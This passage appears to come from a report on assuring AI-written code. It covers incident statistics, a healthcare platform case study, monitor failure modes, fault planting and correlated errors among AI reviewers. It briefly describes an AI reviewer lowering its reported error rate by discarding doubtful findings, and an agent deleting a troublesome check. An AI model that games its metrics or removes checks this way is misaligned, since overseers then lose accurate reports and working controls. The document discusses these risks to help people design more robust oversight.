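The most quoted numbers come from Faros, which sells a platform for measuring software engineering. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* gives newer results, along with survey findings from New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Another figure comes from a report by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, summarised in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a study by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that compared AI-written code with code written by people.

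| Result | What it counts | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Up 242.7% (Faros, April) | Production incidents per merged pull request | Teams with low and high AI adoption |
| Up 14.5% (Faros, later) | The same ratio | A newer set of data |
| 78% (New Relic) | Organisations reporting that production incidents had risen | Answers to a survey |
| From 5% to 6% (DORA) | Changes that fail | A model of a company before and after it adopts AI |
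| 1.7 times as many (CodeRabbit) | Issues in the code of 470 pull requests | AI-generated and human-written code |

None of these is a measured rate of incidents caused by AI-written code. Faros comes closest, because it counts outages, security events and system failures that reached real users. But it compares teams, and a team that uses a lot of AI may also have newer products, grow faster or keep better records of incidents. Its incidents could also come from code that people wrote.

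Faros's headline figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Monthly incidents rose only 57.9%, so the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.58 ÷ 3.43 ≈ 0.46). Yet Faros lists a 16.2% rise in the merge rate among the gains from AI. Faros may have averaged the ratio over teams, which would give a few teams with very few pull requests a large effect. The figure dropped to 14.5% in the newer data, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the first number. Faros interprets the drop as a sign that the quality of each change has stabilised, but a different mix of teams might also explain it.

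In the New Relic result, an organisation that went from 10 incidents to 11 counts the same as one that went from 10 to 100. Unlike the DORA model, the result also doesn't separate the effect of riskier changes from the effect of making more of them. If a company makes 1,000 changes and 5% fail, it has 50 failures. If it makes 2,000 and 6% fail, it has 120, and most of the increase comes from the number of changes. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* repeats the 242% figure, which matches the one from Faros and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

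Independent researchers have mostly studied open-source projects, where they can see who or what opened each change but rarely learn about outages. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people in the same repositories, and tracked the 26,283 merged requests for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A company's average on such measures for AI-written code may therefore depend heavily on which agent it uses.

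*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) also follows code after it is merged, and counts later modifications, defects and vulnerabilities. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* counts breaking changes, which can break other code that relies on the changed part. These counts measure the code itself better than a survey of managers does, but they don't show whether users were affected, because a defect may have been repaired before any user encountered it. Flat revert rates, like those at the company He and colleagues studied, don't show this either.

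Any company can collect the missing evidence if it labels each change as agent-written or human-written and traces each incident to the change that caused it, but it would need a lot of incidents. Suppose the refund shop finds 12 incidents from 4,000 agent-written changes and 3 from 1,000 human-written ones. Both rates are 0.3%, but the human rate is based on only three incidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.88%. The agents could be five times as risky as the shop's programmers or a third as risky. To find out, several companies would have to combine their counts, using the same definition of an incident and comparing changes of similar difficulty.

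## How can one tell whether the checks themselves work?

When a monitor raises no alerts, there may be nothing wrong, or the monitor may be broken. If the program that watches the shop's refunds crashed in March, it would raise no alerts in April, but a working program would also raise none if no refunds were faulty that month. Passing tests and clean reviews are ambiguous in the same way.

### A platform its operator couldn't read

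Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe software that coding agents built to help a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. The woman in charge of the software, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering, so she couldn't check the code by reading it. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account, where possible, with six months of project records.

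She developed her controls by trial and error. Eventually a change went through these steps:

1. The agent re-read a rulebook, the current task lists and instructions for recurring jobs, because a new session remembers nothing of earlier ones.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's plan.
3. The agent wrote the code, and the project's tests ran.
4. Another agent reviewed the change in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation that had produced it.
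5. The operator tried the feature on a private copy of the platform.
6. If she approved it, the change went to production.

File permissions and the system's design prevented the coding agents from accessing patients' live data. For difficult decisions, the operator gave the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing one another's replies. She also had new agents audit wider parts of the system. After confirming a fault, she asked an agent to fix it, look for similar ones and propose a rulebook lesson, which she could accept or reject.

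This worked well for anything she could try herself, such as a scheduling page. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had run to the end. For those she relied on reports from other software, and the worst failures of her checks occurred there.

### Four checks that misled her

Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. They were watching a *proxy*, something that is easier to measure than the outcome and usually accompanies it. The refund shop could make the same mistake in several ways:

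| The monitor confirms that | The backup could still be useless because |
|---|---|
| The backup job started | It stopped halfway |
| A new file appeared | The file is empty |
| The file is as large as usual | Nobody has the key to decrypt it |
| The file opens | It leaves out the refunds |

The shop would learn much more by restoring the backup on a separate machine and comparing its refund total for yesterday with the live system's. If that takes too long every night, the shop could do this weekly and use the quicker checks in between.

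The operator also had an audit that stopped running without reporting a failure. An alarm triggered by bad results doesn't go off when there are no results. The remedy is to set a deadline, so that a program on another machine raises an alert if no audit report arrives by 6 a.m. The report should also give the number of items examined, because an audit that examined nothing can still correctly report "no problems found".

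In a third case, checks that produced no result disappeared from the reported pass rate. Suppose that a team schedules 100 checks, 80 of them report and 78 pass:

- pass rate on the dashboard = 78 ÷ 80 = 97.5%
- share known to have passed = 78 ÷ 100 = 78%

Of the 100 checks, 78 passed, two failed and 20 returned no result, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. The dashboard counts only the checks that returned a result. Its figure would be a fair estimate if checks went missing at random, but a check of the payment database may be missing because the database is down. The figure can also improve as things get worse, since it would rise to 100% (78 out of 78) if the two failing checks crashed too.

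In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) warns that an AI code reviewer can report a lower error rate by discarding its doubtful findings, but the rate doesn't show how many real faults were among them. A dashboard can mislead in a similar way if it hides missing results. To avoid this, a team can keep the list of scheduled checks separate from the results and report, for example, "78 passed, 2 failed, 20 missing". A person should approve any removal from the list, because an agent could otherwise delete a troublesome check.

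The most damaging failure came from a monitor that treated legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Suppose a shop has a nightly job that takes 50 minutes, and a monitor restarts any job still running after 30. The job never finishes, and by morning the monitor may have restarted it 16 times. A false alert would have taken only a few minutes of someone's time. The monitor should check for progress, such as the number of payments processed, and alert a person if one restart doesn't help.

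### Four questions for any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents. Each can be put as a question about a check, and the shop can answer it by experiment on a test copy of its system:

| Question | An experiment |
|---|---|
| Did the check observe the outcome? | Remove the refunds from a backup and see whether the monitor objects |
| Did it run? | Switch off the audit for a night and see whether anyone gets an alert |
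| Are missing results visible? | Hold back ten results and see whether the report mentions them |
| What may it do by itself? | Start a slow but healthy job and see whether the monitor interferes |

The program that raises an alert when an audit is missing could fail too, and so could anything that monitors it. But each monitor can be simpler than what it monitors. Comparing a list of 100 scheduled checks with a list of results takes a few lines of code, and a person can confirm once a month that the alert still works.

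The case can't show that the operator's controls made the platform safer. It covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, and the operator helped create both the software and the controls she described. The failures are better evidence than the successes, because a single incident proves that a check can mislead in this way. It doesn't prove that such incidents are common, and others may have gone undiscovered.

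Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with 84 items from four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the items (82%). That is a good result for someone without training, although the references are public and the models may have learned from them. It shows only that a check exists for each of those 69 items, so a backup monitor that watches a proxy could count as coverage.

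### Planting faults

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. On her project, known failures were deliberately recreated to confirm that the tests caught them. Mutation testing similarly plants faults in code to see whether the tests catch them. A team can also plant faults to check monitors and AI reviewers, and the share that each one finds is an estimate of its recall.

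For the shop, someone who didn't build the checks could prepare 40 faults, such as an excessive refund in a test feed of payments or a recorded session in which an agent opens the live database. If the checks find 30, their measured recall is 75%. With only 40 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 87%.

The test should also include correct work, to measure how often the check raises false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of hardware designs written as code, one faulty and one correct, showing them one design at a time. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the faulty designs but rejected 59% of the correct ones. An alert should count as a success only if it identifies the actual fault. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty, but gave the right reason for only 41%.

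Someone should also read the alerts on the supposedly sound cases. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor examine 74 scientific reports that were meant to be correct. It flagged 12, and eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes Dong had made while preparing the reports.

Repeating tests on the same few planted faults doesn't make up for having so few faults. Kwon tested two versions of a reviewer on eight planted faults, three times each. One version found the fault in 22 of 24 trials and the other in 14. If all the trials were independent, two equally good versions would differ that much by chance only 1.7% of the time. When Kwon treated the three trials of each fault as a group, the figure rose to 6.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. In most cases a version found a fault all three times or never, so the repeats added little information.

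### Are planted faults too easy?

Mahmud compared planted and real faults directly in 42 designs that had one of each. The real faults came from code that language models had written. The 12 models acting as reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted faults (1.8%) and 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). Testing these reviewers only with planted faults would therefore have underestimated their miss rate on real faults by a factor of about three.

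A likely reason is that a planted fault often changes one symbol in otherwise correct code, while a model's mistake is in code that it wrote to look right. In the refund service, changing > to ≥ makes a line look odd, but when the agent failed to add up earlier refunds, every line it wrote still looked reasonable.

Planted faults can leave other clues that help a reviewer find them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted an error in a function that deals with the gas industry's working day. The function also contained an unused reference to a time tool. One AI reviewer found the error in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed the reference.

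Some artificial bugs look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), experienced programmers told AI-made bugs from real ones only 55% of the time. But they saw each bug next to its fix, so the result doesn't show that AI-made bugs are as hard to find as real ones.

Testing checks on real faults from a project's history avoids this problem. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed between January 2025 and July 2026, then asked AI agents to examine the code as it stood at the start of that period. The best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs. An agent auditing a whole project in one session found less than 1%, so *PROBE* split each project into small groups of files.

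A history of fixes also has gaps. Most of the agents' findings weren't in it, yet a panel of AI judges considered 84% of those missing findings to be real bugs. Agents and maintainers tended to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while failures to handle some kind of input the code should support made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A test that mostly alters symbols could therefore overstate an AI reviewer's ability, since it plants the kind of fault that AI reviewers report most readily. The shop should also plant faults that omit whole steps, such as adding up earlier refunds, and include faults from its own past incidents.

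### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. Out of 100 faults, the first misses 20. If the checks' errors are independent, the second misses 20% of those, so four get past both. If the checks miss exactly the same faults, the second catches none of the 20 that the first missed.

Most pairs lie somewhere between. If m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

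share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured such correlations among AI judges of product labels. The average was 0.34 for models from different families and 0.53 within a family. Labelling products isn't code review, but these values give an idea of how much the correlation matters:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
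| 0.34 | 9.4% |
| 0.53 | 12.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

Other studies find that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87%. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

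Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent voters a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so their nine votes provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was whatever most human readers had chosen. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder version of the problem, with ten AI judges providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

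### Do agents make the same mistakes in code?

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), running 48 agent-written programs on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

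Using another company's agent or another programming language didn't remove the overlap. One task required the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, about as often as a single program with the circle mistake, because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

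AI code reviewers also tend to find and miss the same bugs. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding a second model's findings to the first's lowered the combined score for precision and recall because the second model added more false alarms than new bugs. Paina and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times. Other models usually found the bugs that Luna found every time (87%), but rarely found the ones it always missed (5%).

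### What does another check add?

Running the same model again can help if its answers vary. In another of Dong's tests, one reading by an AI auditor found 10.7% of the faults in short programs that had already passed their visible tests. Eight readings together found 30.0%, but they also wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. When Mahmud ran models five times and took a majority vote, accuracy didn't improve, because all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. A majority vote also discards any fault that only one run finds.

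A fresh session removes the influence of the author's earlier reasoning. *On the risk of coding before testing* reports an experiment in which models' tests caught more faults when the models hadn't seen the faulty code. But a fresh session of the same model has the same training, and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. The healthcare platform's reviewing agents had fresh sessions but came from the same model family as the builder, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the agents may have shared the builder's blind spots.

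A different model may catch errors that the first lacks the knowledge to find. Zietsman gave four AI reviewers a program that swapped the reserve-fuel rules for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini found the error, and it did so in all five runs. Claude marked the swapped values as correct. But all four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. A model can't check code against a rule that exists only in the shop's own documents unless someone supplies the rule. OpenAI's use of several monitors has the same limit, since a second model helps only if it catches what the first one misses. A second model can also add false alarms. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three model families, they found 48.2% of the faults but flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

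Human and AI reviewers partly complement each other. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings from Claude Opus 5 included 64% of the bugs that people had found only after merging a change, but left out about 20% of the bugs that people had caught before merging.

Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another model. Dong compared an AI auditor with a program that checks whether the numbers in a report match its source files. The program caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code.

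Dong also planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data. A program with fixed rules found 92, the AI auditor found 65, and together they found 112. If their misses had been independent, there would have been about 26 faults that both missed (140 × 48/140 × 75/140). There were 28, so these two checks were close to independent, unlike the pairs of models above. The tables were small and the faults artificial, so the result may not hold for a large codebase.

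The monitor that adds up the payment company's payouts would probably be more useful for checking the shop's refund limit than a third AI reviewer. It works even if every reviewer misreads the code in the same way, but it won't catch the mistake if the shop wrote down the wrong limit.
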